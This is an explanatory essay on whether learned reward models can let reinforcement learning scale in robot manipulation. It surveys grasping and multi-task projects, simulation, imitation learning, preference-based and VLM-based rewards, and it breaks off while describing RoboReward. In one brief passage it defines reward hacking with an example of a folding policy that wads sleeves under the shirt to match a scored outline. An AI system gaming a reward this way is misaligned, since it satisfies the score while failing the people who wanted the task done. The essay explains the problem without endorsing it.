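# Can learned reward models make reinforcement learning scale in robotics?

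## Robot policies, rewards and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has produced programs that mastered board games, and it is now a routine part of training language models. It has played a much smaller part in robot manipulation, which involves grasping and moving objects. One common explanation is that household chores, unlike games, have no built-in score. Researchers now train reward models to supply that score, and the question is whether these models are good enough for reinforcement learning to improve robots as much as it and scale improved language models.

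### Scoring a folded shirt

A two-armed robot might be told to "fold the shirt" when the crumpled shirt in front of it is one it has never handled. Its cameras produce grids of colour values. An automatic score would have to be a function of those grids that is high for a well-folded shirt and low for everything else, and nobody knows how to write that function down.

People have written narrower scoring programs. In *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm*, Hoque, Shivakumar and colleagues (2022) scored folds of a blue T-shirt on a bright pink mat by overlap and wrinkling. To measure overlap, a program picked out the shirt by its colour, shifted and rotated a template of the desired fold to find the best fit, and divided the area the two shapes shared by the total area they covered together. It estimated wrinkling as the fraction of pixels inside the shirt that an edge detector marked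 as edges.

This works only because the researchers fixed everything the score depends on, assuming one garment and one target shape, both known in advance. On a striped shirt the edge detector would count the stripes, and with long sleeves the template would be wrong. Even on the blue T-shirt the wrinkle measure was unreliable. The picture of the ideal fold scored 0.093, where lower is better, and folds by a human operator averaged 0.088, although those folds reached an overlap of only 0.74, against 0.98 for the ideal. The difference in wrinkle scores is well within the noise of five trials, but a measure that cannot separate the ideal fold from rather approximate copies of it is a poor measure of neatness.

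The state of cloth is especially hard to determine because a camera captures only the top layer. *Enabling Visual Action Planning for Object Manipulation through Latent Space Roadmap* (2021) reports that plans could be checked automatically for correctness in its simulated tasks, but not for a real T-shirt, because the true state of the cloth was unknown.

Researchers instead decide what counts as folded and then inspect the result. In *RARM* (2026), an attempt on a flat orange shirt succeeds only if the robot completes three stages in order (fold one side across, turn the shirt by 45 degrees, fold the side now nearest the left arm across) and the result lies inside a target footprint on the table. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, had people check each attempt for fold quality and placement, then reduced the answers to a yes or no. Both definitions are sensible, but a fold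 that passes one could easily fail the other.

### The vocabulary, through the shirt

A *policy* is the trained function that turns a robot's sensor readings and instruction into movements. For the shirt, the policy takes in camera images, joint positions and the words "fold the shirt", and outputs commands to the arms, fifty times a second on the robots of Amin and colleagues. The usual way to obtain a policy is *imitation learning*, in which people steer the arms through many folds and training adjusts the policy until it copies the recorded demonstrations.

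Many recent policies are built on a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model trained on images and text that answers in text. Given a photograph of the table, a VLM might answer that the shirt is inside out. A VLM extended to also output robot movements is called a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Amin and colleagues describe one such model, π∗0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence.

A *rollout* is one recorded attempt by a policy at a task. Here it starts with the crumpled shirt and ends when the shirt is folded or time runs out. An *intervention* is when a person takes over the arms during a rollout, for example to free a snagged sleeve. A *reset* returns the task to its starting state for the next attempt, here by crumpling the shirt again. On most real robots, a person has to do this by hand.

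*Reinforcement learning* (RL) lets the policy act, scores the results and makes well-scored behaviour more likely. For a task as long as folding it rarely begins from nothing. It begins from a *base policy*, usually the product of imitation, that already folds the shirt some of the time. The score is the *reward*, a number attached to a step or to a whole attempt. The aim fits on one line. In the notation of Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, apart from the letter $J$, RL looks for the policy that maximises

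$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $t$ numbers the steps of an attempt, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over all the rollouts that $\pi$ can produce, since the policy and the cloth both behave somewhat differently each time. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards more the further off they are. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the next reward matters at $\gamma=0$, and that the learner becomes more far-sighted as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

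The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ matters for folding because a hard garment takes minutes. At fifty steps a second and $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten seconds away is weighted at less than one per cent of its full value. So $\gamma$ has to be very close to one or be left out. Amin and colleagues leave it out of their total, which causes no problem when every attempt ends.

The formula does not specify $r_t$. Amin and colleagues use a rule that would suit almost any task. Each step gives a reward of −1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failed ending brings a large penalty. The total reward for a successful fold is therefore minus the number of steps it took, and training pushes the policy towards folds that are correct and fast. The only part of the rule specific to shirts is the final judgement of whether the fold succeeded, which a person makes.

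RL trains a policy to increase its reward, even when that reward is badly chosen. If the reward measures only the garment's outline, a policy could score well by wadding the sleeves underneath and pressing the bundle into the right rectangle. Earning a high reward without doing what was wanted is called *reward hacking*.

### Reward models and value functions

A *reward model* is a trained model that predicts the reward, usually from video and a written instruction. Reward models are also used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the reward model replaces the environment as the source of rewards, and how developers fit it to human preferences. In robotics, the simplest kind is a *success detector*, which outputs only whether the task is complete, such as whether a shirt is folded. A *progress reward* measures how far along the task is.

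Progress is harder to measure than success. One way is to use the share of the task's usual time that each step takes. In one set of human demonstrations in *SARM* (2025), grabbing the T-shirt from a pile and moving it to the centre took about 10% of the time, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. By this measure, a freshly flattened shirt is 35% done. But a shirt may also be flat because the robot botched a fold and undid it, and a single image cannot distinguish the two cases. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that progress is a hidden state that depends on what has happened so far, and that one frame may not contain enough evidence to recover it.

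A *value function* predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation under a given policy. With the reward that Amin and colleagues use, the reward still to come in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. It equals the reward collected while acting, plus the value afterwards, minus the value before.

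As an invented example, suppose the value function gives a half-folded shirt a value of −6,000, meaning it is two minutes from done. The robot acts for one second, which costs 50, and the new value is −5,900. The advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = +50, because the robot made two seconds' worth of progress in one second. If an arm instead swings up and crumples the shirt, and the value falls to −9,000, the advantage is −50 − 9,000 + 6,000 = −3,050, or about a minute lost. Amin and colleagues show a real case from a laundry rollout that eventually succeeded, in which their learned value function dropped when the left arm crumpled an already folded shirt.

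People often confuse reward models, which judge how good something the robot did was, with value functions, which predict how well the task will go from here. Reward depends on the task and what people want from it, while value also depends on the policy, so the same half-folded shirt has a high value under a policy that folds well and a low value under one that folds badly.

Zhang and colleagues point out that published models with similar names output different things, and that researchers may read a single score between 0 and 1 as progress, likelihood of success, value or closeness to a goal image. Lee and colleagues do distinguish reward from value. They contrast their own test of reward prediction, which includes failed attempts, with an earlier leaderboard that tests VLMs as value estimators on successful videos only.

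The distinction between a value function and a reward model affects what counts as evidence. In π∗0.6 the learned component is a value function, and people judge success. Its results therefore bear on whether RL can improve a VLA when it has trustworthy outcome labels, but they are not evidence that a learned reward model can provide those labels. The distinction also affects whether more rollouts can correct a mistake. If a value function rates half-folded shirts too highly, further rollouts with accurate labels at the end will correct it, and Amin and colleagues retrain theirs after each round of practice. More rollouts will not correct a reward model that scores badly folded shirts too highly, because its own output is the label.

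### The claim

The claim under examination has three parts.

1. RL for robot manipulation failed, until recently, to scale in the way that the training of language models did.
2. A main cause was the lack of a reward signal for tasks whose success nobody can write as a formula.
3. Learned reward models that are decent, though not perfect, now remove that obstacle, including for ambiguous general tasks.

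The first part could be true and the second false if robots have lagged mostly because they lacked data or a sense of touch. Lee and colleagues come close to asserting the second part when they write that the absence of accurate and informative reward models has severely limited RL on real robots. But "accurate" is a higher bar than "decent", so agreeing with them does not settle the third part. Rewards are also only one of the things people currently provide. Amin and colleagues list reward labels, interventions and resets as the human effort their system depends on, and even a perfect reward model would directly replace only the labels.

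As it stands the claim is too loose to test, because "decent", "scale" and "ambiguous general task" could each mean almost anything.

Average error is a useful early signal of whether a reward model is "decent", but it is a weak definition of the word. Lee and colleagues measure it on a five-point progress scale, so an error below 1 means the prediction is on average within one level of the correct label. In simulation, on three manipulation tasks, reward models with lower error also led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But a reward model could be exactly right about nine shirts in ten and give full marks to the tenth, whose back is bunched up out of sight of the camera. Its average error would be at most 0.4, which looks excellent, yet training against it may well produce a policy that bunches up the back of every shirt. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that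 a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimator of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

A better definition is based on the policy that the reward model helps train. Suppose two copies of the same base policy are trained on equal numbers of rollouts, with one copy's rollouts scored by the reward model and the other's by people. People then judge the resulting folds without knowing which policy made them. The reward model is decent if its policy comes within a preset margin of the other policy and does not fall behind as training continues.

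Reinforcement learning would scale in robotics if more rollouts and more computing power brought steady gains across a broad, fixed set of tasks, including some the robot never practised, while the human hours spent per task went down. Both the gains and the hours can be measured, and a claim about scale needs both. Over two rounds of practice, Amin and colleagues raised the number of T-shirts and shorts their robots folded per hour by 50%. That is a real gain, but it covers one family of garments, and they trained a separate specialist for each task, so it does not by itself show scaling.

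An *ambiguous task* is one whose instruction, such as "tidy the table", does not specify a single checkable end state. "Fold the shirt" is also ambiguous until somebody adds a footprint or a template. In one of their experiments, Amin and colleagues required the collar to be centred and facing up, which removed most of the ambiguity. A fair test of the third part of the claim would use the instruction as an ordinary person would give it and collect judgements from several people. How often they disagree limits how well any reward model can agree with them. "General" also requires the same reward model to work for shirts, tables and dishes without new training for each.

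Few people in the field would dispute that rewards matter. They disagree about what is holding robots back most, and five views recur:

- Better reward models are the missing piece, and training them on large and varied collections of robot video, failures included, will supply it.
- Robots should improve by practising real jobs, with people judging the outcomes and stepping in when things go wrong.
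- More demonstrations and larger pretraining will carry imitation learning most of the way, and leave RL a finishing role.
- Simulators offer cheap rollouts and exact rewards, so the effort belongs there and in *sim-to-real transfer*, which means using on a physical robot a policy trained in a simulator.
- Cameras miss the contact and slip that decide whether a gripper holds one layer of cloth or two, so better touch sensing matters more than better scoring.

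## Why robot learning did not scale as language models did

Each of these views implies a different reason why robot learning fell behind. Much of the evidence comes from three projects, published between 2018 and 2021, that tried to scale reinforcement learning for manipulation. All three had a working reward and each obtained it differently, so they are a reasonable test of whether rewards were the obstacle.

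### Half a million grasps

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms at Google to pick objects out of a bin, using one camera behind each arm's shoulder. They chose a task that a robot can score for itself. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and the camera took a picture. The arm then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took another. If enough pixels had changed, something had fallen out of the gripper and the attempt earned 1; otherwise it earned 0. The test was easy to run but slightly inaccurate. Of the 28 failures it recorded for the best policy, 3 were successful grasps.

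The policy came from a *Q-function*, which is a value function that takes a candidate action as input along with the present situation. In simplified form, training pulls the prediction $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. To act, the robot samples 64 candidate movements, keeps the 6 that the Q-function rates highest, and samples again around those. A Q-function can learn from attempts that any earlier policy made, so a grasp from the first week was still useful months later. Over four months the arms made about 580,000.

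More data did help. The policy picked up unfamiliar test objects 78% of the time when trained on 320,000 stored grasps, and 87% when trained on all 580,000. Another 28,000 grasps, which the policy made itself as training continued, raised the rate to 96%. The policy also developed behaviors that nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip on it.

The system scaled to new objects but had only one skill. Its reward could not have supported many more, because subtracting one picture from another shows that the robot picked something up, but not what it was.

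### Twelve tasks with learned success detectors

Teaching a robot hundreds of skills is impractical if each one takes half a million attempts. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the attempts needed per skill by training one policy on twelve tasks at once. The tasks were lifting any object, lifting one of seven particular kinds of object (such as a banana, a can or a carrot), and placing an object on a divided plate, sometimes in a particular section.

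The reward came from a learned success detector, a single network that took the task number and the final images of an attempt from three cameras, and output the probability of success. To set up a new task, a person spent about half an hour filming successful outcomes and near misses, such as food lying beside the plate. People then labelled images from the robots' own attempts until the detector was reliable, which took about 5,000 images per task.

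On images from a robot that the researchers had held out of training, the detectors passed at most 2% of failures and missed at most 10% of successes on any task. That is good, though a little less good than it looks, because successes were rare. The held-out images for lifting a bottle contained 430 successes and 6,042 failures. A detector that misses 5% of the successes and passes 1% of the failures would report about 410 real successes and 60 false ones, so roughly one in eight of the rewards would be undeserved. (The published rates are rounded, so the true share could be rather higher or lower.)

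The robots made nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months, and the resulting policy succeeded 58% of the time on average. These are eight of the twelve tasks as Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues report them:

| Task | Attempts collected for it | Successes the detector missed | Failures the detector passed | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift any object | 635,000 | 1% | 2% | 89% |
| Lift the carrot | 80,000 | 0% | 1% | 70% |
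| Place anywhere on the plate | 30,000 | 1% | 2% | 85% |
| Lift the bottle | 11,000 | 5% | 1% | 69% |
| Lift the banana | 9,000 | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| Lift the box | 6,000 | 1% | 1% | 29% |
| Place in the bottom section | 5,000 | 2% | 1% | 87% |
| Place in the top-left section | 4,000 | 10% | 0% | 53% |

The policy did worst at lifting the box, where the detector was nearly perfect, so detector accuracy does not explain which tasks went badly. The researchers attribute the differences partly to difficulty and largely to the amount of data per task. The lifting tasks fit that explanation fairly well, though placing in the bottom section is an obvious exception.

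Their comparisons of training methods are more informative, because the recorded attempts and the detectors stayed the same. A shared policy that used each attempt only for its own task succeeded 32% of the time on average. When the researchers balanced the training batches so that rare tasks and rare successes carried as much weight as common ones, the average rose to 55%. Letting similar tasks share attempts raised it to 58%, but sharing every attempt with every task, without balancing, produced an average of 21%. In a separate test, a policy trained only to lift a sausage, on 12,000 successful attempts and 4,600 failures, succeeded 3% of the time. The twelve-task policy learned from the same successful sausage lifts, plus a very large number of failures borrowed from other tasks, and succeeded 39% of the time.

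The results also showed signs of the kind of scaling seen in language models. Training on twelve tasks instead of two, with the same data, improved performance even on the original two. New tasks also took fewer attempts to learn. The seven robots made 11,000 attempts at lifting a cloth in less than a day, after which the extended policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 33% for a policy trained without the earlier data. Another 10,000 attempts raised the extended policy's success rate to 92%.

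But the rewards did not transfer to new tasks automatically. Each new task needed its own filmed examples and labels, and the network identified tasks by number rather than by description. Success also had to be visible in the last image, which can show that a robot has picked up a banana but not that the back of a folded shirt is bunched up underneath.

### A robot hand trained in simulation

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) avoided the reward problem by training a policy for a five-fingered hand entirely in a simulator, which always has the cube's exact position. The reward at each step was the reduction in distance to the current goal, plus 5 for reaching the goal and minus 20 for dropping the cube. An ordinary puzzle-solving program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to handle the cube.

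No simulator matches a real cube exactly, so the team varied the simulation's friction, object sizes, gravity and lighting, among other things. An algorithm widened the variation as the policy improved. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

This also scaled, in one sense. On an easier task, turning a block to match a target, the real hand's average run of successes grew from 1.4 to 32 (the maximum was 50) as training became longer and more varied. On the cube, the best policy completed a sequence equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials, and half the sequence in six. It used sensors inside the cube that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence.

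With exact rewards, automatic resets and thousands of years of simulated practice, a team trained a robot hand to do one task, which it usually failed to finish. This was still remarkable for a robot hand, but the method did not make the next task much easier, because somebody would first have to model that task in the simulator.

In July 2021 the press reported that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team (Oitzman 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, *The Robot Report*, citing VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*). The news came from a podcast interview with Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the team (Weights & Biases, *What could make AI conscious?*). Zaremba said the shortage of data was "holding us back". The team had at first believed that self-generated data and reinforcement learning would take it very far. He had since concluded that pretraining,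 as in the language model GPT-3, produced capability about a hundred times more cheaply, and robotics had no comparable data to pretrain on.

He did not call the approach a failure. He thought a company devoted to robotics would have continued the work, but OpenAI's aim was general intelligence. The other difficulties he listed were that video models need far more computing power than text models and that very large models are hard to run fast enough to control a robot. He did not mention rewards, but this is weak evidence that they don't limit robot learning, because his team had worked in a simulator where rewards were exact.

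### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known version of the data diagnosis comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At one year of data per calendar year, the wait is

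$$\frac{100{,}000-1}{1}\approx 100{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Goldberg takes the conversion from words to years from another researcher's post, but it is easy to check roughly. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, a plausible size for a large model's training text.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that data collection stays at its present rate. If the rate doubled every year instead, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year, and 10,000 robots recording around the clock would collect that much in ten years. Goldberg does not expect the rate to stay constant. He argues that conventional engineering can make robots useful enough to put to work now, and that working robots will collect the data. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose sorting machines gathered 22 years of data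 in four years. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this approach, and the machines' data covers only parcel sorting. His proposal is also contested, with The Robot Report describing a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering.

The 100,000-year estimate also assumes that a year of robot data is worth a year of reading. The 13,000 simulated years behind OpenAI's hand would cover 13% of the gap, and they produced one skill. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues collected 800,000 attempts averaging 25 seconds each, which is less than eight months of robot time, and produced twelve simple skills on a real robot. Simulated and real experience are not equivalent, and a policy that starts from nothing wastes most of its practice, but the comparison suggests that variety matters at least as much as total duration. The gap is real,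 but the 100,000-year figure is better read as an illustration of its size than as a forecast.

### Resets, robot time and policies that never succeed

A language model practising mathematics only needs the prompt again to start its next attempt, but a robot's surroundings must first be reset. The twelve-task system automated this with two bins on a motorised hinge, which tipped the objects back into place. Each robot could make about 3,300 attempts a day, and the seven together about 23,000. At that rate, 800,000 attempts would have taken five weeks, but the project took 16 months. Part of the difference is due to the pandemic, which interrupted the work, and a later move to a different laboratory, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to the difficulty of running robots. Tipping objects back into place is also about as easy as resets get. No comparable device exists to crumple a shirt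 so that a robot can practise folding it again, or to dirty a kitchen so that it can practise cleaning.

Weak starting policies were a more basic problem, because RL can't start learning without some successes. When Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues tried starting from random movements, the robot earned a reward too rarely to learn. So they wrote a crude script that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and lifted. The script worked 15–30% of the time, and the learned policy took over once its own success rate reached 50%. The twelve-task project also began with scripts, one for picking that worked about 10% of the time and one for placing that worked 47%.

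Scripts like these soon become inadequate as tasks get longer. In an invented task with five stages, a starting policy that completes each stage one time in five would complete the whole task about once in 3,125 attempts. At 25 seconds an attempt, that is one success for every 22 hours of practice. Even a perfect success detector would not help, because it would output zero on almost every attempt. A progress reward could partly make up for the weak starting policy, because it gives credit for completing the second stage even when the third fails.

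A script that succeeds can still be a poor source of data. In a simulated test, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues trained on 300,000 steps from their script and got a policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The same number of steps from a half-trained policy gave 37%, although the script and the half-trained policy succeeded at about the same rate. An equal mixture of the two datasets gave 86%. The script almost always moved down at first and then up, so its data contained little information about what happens when the gripper does anything else.

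### The turn to copying

Imitation learning avoids several of these problems. It needs no reward, because training only compares the policy's movements with the demonstrator's. The policy also doesn't have to find a first success by luck, because the demonstrations already contain successes. Imitation learning still needs data, so laboratories began to pool theirs. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which involved 21 institutions, released more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot. That is not many more than the 800,000 attempts one group had already made with seven identical arms, but the pooled data was more varied. Researchers hoped that a policy trained on many robots and tasks would learn new ones more easily.

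Copying has two weaknesses of its own, and the first is that errors compound. A demonstrator who folds well rarely gets the shirt into a mess, so the demonstrations contain few examples of getting out of one. Suppose a policy makes a serious slip with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and stays lost afterwards because nothing in its training resembles the situation it is now in. A slip at step $t$ of an attempt lasting $T$ steps spoils the remaining $T-t$, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

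$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^{2}$$

as long as slips are rare. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the damage. A two-minute fold at fifty steps a second has 6,000 steps. If the policy slips once in 10,000 steps and never recovers, about 45% of its attempts fail, even though it acts correctly 99.99% of the time until something goes wrong.

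Real policies recover from some mistakes. If recovery takes about $k$ steps, the damage is closer to $\varepsilon kT$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The natural remedy is therefore to teach recovery. In DAgger, the policy runs, people supply the right action for the situations it reaches, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. This works, but it takes people's time for each task, and Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that people cannot plausibly keep doing it for every new task until the robot is reliable enough.

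The second weakness is that imitation limits a policy to roughly the demonstrator's level. Training penalises any departure from the demonstration, even an improvement, so a policy that folded twice as fast as the operator would count as making errors. This is a particular problem for speed, because people steering robot arms by remote control are slow and careful. Developers can discard the worst demonstrations or replay the movements faster, and a policy might then beat the average demonstrator, but nothing in the training pushes it past the best behaviour it has been shown. RL does push a policy to improve on the behaviour in its data. The grasping policy of 2018 began with data from a script that failed most of the time and ended with a 96% success rate.

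Vedder sees the same pattern in language models, which first learned by imitating text and became more reliable when developers added RL that scored their answers. On this account, robotics researchers attempted the stages in the wrong order, using large-scale RL before they had a pretrained policy for it to improve. That fits Zaremba's explanation and the effort both Google projects put into getting a first success.

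### Was reward the cause?

The three projects are evidence against a strong version of the claim that missing rewards held robots back, because all of them had rewards good enough to learn from and still ran into other limits. The twelve-task project is the strongest evidence, since it used learned success detectors in 2021 and still had an average success rate of 58%. With the same detectors and data, the average ranged from 21% to 58% depending on how the data was handled.

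Labelling may not have been the largest expense either. Even at a generous ten seconds per image, one person can label 5,000 images in about 14 hours. Collecting 6,000 attempts, a typical number for that project's rarer tasks, takes about 42 hours of robot time, and the policy succeeded only about half the time on those tasks. An hour of a person's time costs more than an hour of a robot's, perhaps much more, but labelling alone would not have stopped anyone from adding such tasks.

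This evidence has a selection effect, however, because the researchers chose tasks for which they could get working rewards. A grasp leaves visible evidence, a banana on a plate is easy to photograph, and a simulator can measure the angle of a cube. None of these teams spent 16 months training robots to fold laundry or tidy rooms, and the lack of a reward is one good reason not to try. So although the three projects can show that a reward was not enough, they cannot show how far RL would have got on open-ended tasks with a general reward model.

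The bottleneck has probably moved. In 2018 a general reward model would have been of little use, because no policy could fold a shirt even occasionally and the model would have had almost no successes to reward. Pretraining and pooled demonstrations have since produced base policies that succeed some of the time, which makes a reward useful. The claim that missing rewards were a main cause of the lag is therefore only partly right. They limited which tasks researchers attempted, while data and starting policies limited the results. The claim that missing rewards hold robot learning back now is more plausible, although resets and robot time remain expensive however good the reward model is.

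## How a reward model is learned and used

The success detectors in Google's twelve-task project worked well, but every new task needed its own filmed examples and labels. Researchers have since looked for sources of reward that take less work to create and carry over from one task to the next. Some ask people for judgements that are quicker to give. Others take the reward from the recordings themselves, or from a model trained for another purpose.

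### Judgements from people

A success detector learns by ordinary classification. Its penalty on each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label. For a real success, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30. The method is simple, but somebody has to decide what counts as success, and a near miss gets the same label as an attempt that never got started.

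People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for tasks whose goal people can recognise but not write down, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them.

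The reward model learns to predict these answers. It outputs a score for every step, and the scores in a clip add up to a total $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

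Suppose A totals 2.0 and B totals 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the person preferred A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73=0.31$, and training moves the totals slightly further apart. If the person preferred B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27=1.31$, and training moves the totals closer together. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the totals is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the answer the person did not choose, so it is nearly three times as large for the surprising label as for the expected one.

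The reward model is sensitive to careless answers. If its predicted total rewards for two clips differ by 10, a person who presses the wrong button produces a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, so the loss from a single answer never exceeds about 3.0.

Totals of 102.0 and 101.0 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A model trained on comparisons can therefore rank two bad folds correctly without its scores showing that both are bad. The lack of a fixed zero point also affects RL. Adding the same amount to every step's score doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, but if attempts end on success, a positive amount rewards the policy for taking longer. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to an average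 of zero and a fixed spread, which at least makes the choice of zero explicit.

The policy practised using the reward model's current scores while people compared clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model trained on all their answers so far. Each simulated robot task used 700 comparisons, which took a person between 35 minutes and an hour at three to five seconds each. About an hour of feedback also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. But these robots could practise for as long as the computers ran, and each reward model covered only one task.

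The method became standard through its use in training language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual implementation is a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. A person picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score.

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly, and 1,000 clips make 499,500 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a VLM instead of a person to label clips of a simulated robot arm, either in pairs or in ranked groups. For groups, it uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The probability of the order A, B, C is the probability of choosing A from all three, times the probability of choosing B from the remaining two. One query that ranks four clips gives the order within all six pairs. The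 labels are cheap, but they inherit any biases and errors the VLM has, as Zhang and colleagues warn.

In *reward sketching*, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Serkan Cabi and others, people draw a rough curve of the reward over a whole attempt. A sketch provides far more information than a single label and takes less work than scoring every frame.

### Rewards that need no new labels

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. In a recording of someone successfully folding a shirt, later frames are usually closer to the finished fold than earlier ones, so the fraction of the video that has elapsed can be used as a measure of progress. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. They also trained a separate model to identify which of two frames was closer to the goal.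 Time labels work for any collection of demonstrations, including videos of human hands.

The labels are wrong whenever time passes without progress. If an operator spends 20 seconds of a one-minute fold fumbling with a sleeve, the label rises by a third of its range even though the shirt is no closer to being folded. Recordings may also continue after the operator has finished. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) checked ten recordings from each of their data sources to find where the task ended.

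Other methods use a model that was not trained to judge robots. For example, a model that matches images with captions, such as CLIP, can measure how well the current camera image fits the words "a folded shirt", and the similarity serves as the reward. A half-folded shirt probably fits the caption fairly well too. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough guide to meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress.

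A VLM can also judge a video directly. An earlier method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a video and asks a VLM to write a progress percentage for each. This works fairly well with some of the large commercial models but poorly with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models follow the video well enough and are simply bad at writing numbers. They give the VLM the video so far, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and ask whether the statement is true. The VLM never has to write an answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that its next word would be "True":

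$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid\text{video up to }t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Suppose the probability is 1% at the start of a fold, 10% when the shirt is flat and 80% at the end. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −4.6, −2.3 and −0.2, so flattening the shirt earns about as much credit as folding it, although the probability rises far more during the folding. On the same open VLM, this change of question raised the correlation between score and time from 0.32 to 0.94 on successful videos from Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Any score that rose steadily with time would get 1.0 on this measure, so it can't show whether a model recognises failure.

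Chen and colleagues draw progress curves by rescaling each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest about 1. This makes the curves easy to read, but rescaling requires the complete video and gives the best moment of a failed attempt a score of about 1 too. Detecting success or rewarding a robot while it works therefore requires the original scores.

A language model can also write the reward as a program. Zhang and colleagues describe how, in Eureka, a language model writes the reward code and then revises it based on the results of policy training. People can read and correct such a program. But it computes the reward from numbers, which Chen and colleagues point out Eureka takes from a simulator. A real robot has no sensor that detects whether a sleeve is trapped under a shirt. The program may also run exactly as written and still not reward what the person wanted.

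Most recent general-purpose reward models are instead VLMs trained further on robot videos labeled with scores. Some output the state of the task at the end, others output progress at every frame, and others output only whether the last movement helped or hurt. For all three kinds, developers need videos that deserve low scores.

### Why failures are the scarce ingredient

Robots often fail, but the large public datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, which nearly always show success. Lee and colleagues gave the top score to every demonstration they took from Open X-Embodiment. A reward model trained only on these demonstrations could reach zero loss by giving every video the top score, whatever it showed.

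Early in RL training, a reward model must judge mainly failures, because the base policy fails most of the time. In the robot experiments of Lee and colleagues, the base policy started with success rates of 5% and 10% on two tasks. Demonstrations contain few of the bad situations that an exploring policy gets into.

Failed attempts are easier to collect than to label. If a robot folds one sleeve, drops the shirt and picks it up inside out, elapsed time is useless as a label for its progress, and two people might reasonably put that progress at 10% and 40%. Two recent models, RoboReward and Robometer, address this problem differently.

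### RoboReward

RoboReward, the model that Lee and colleagues trained, takes the video of a whole attempt and the instruction, and outputs a whole number from 1 to 5. The number depends only on the final state:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
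- 4: the result is nearly right, and one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

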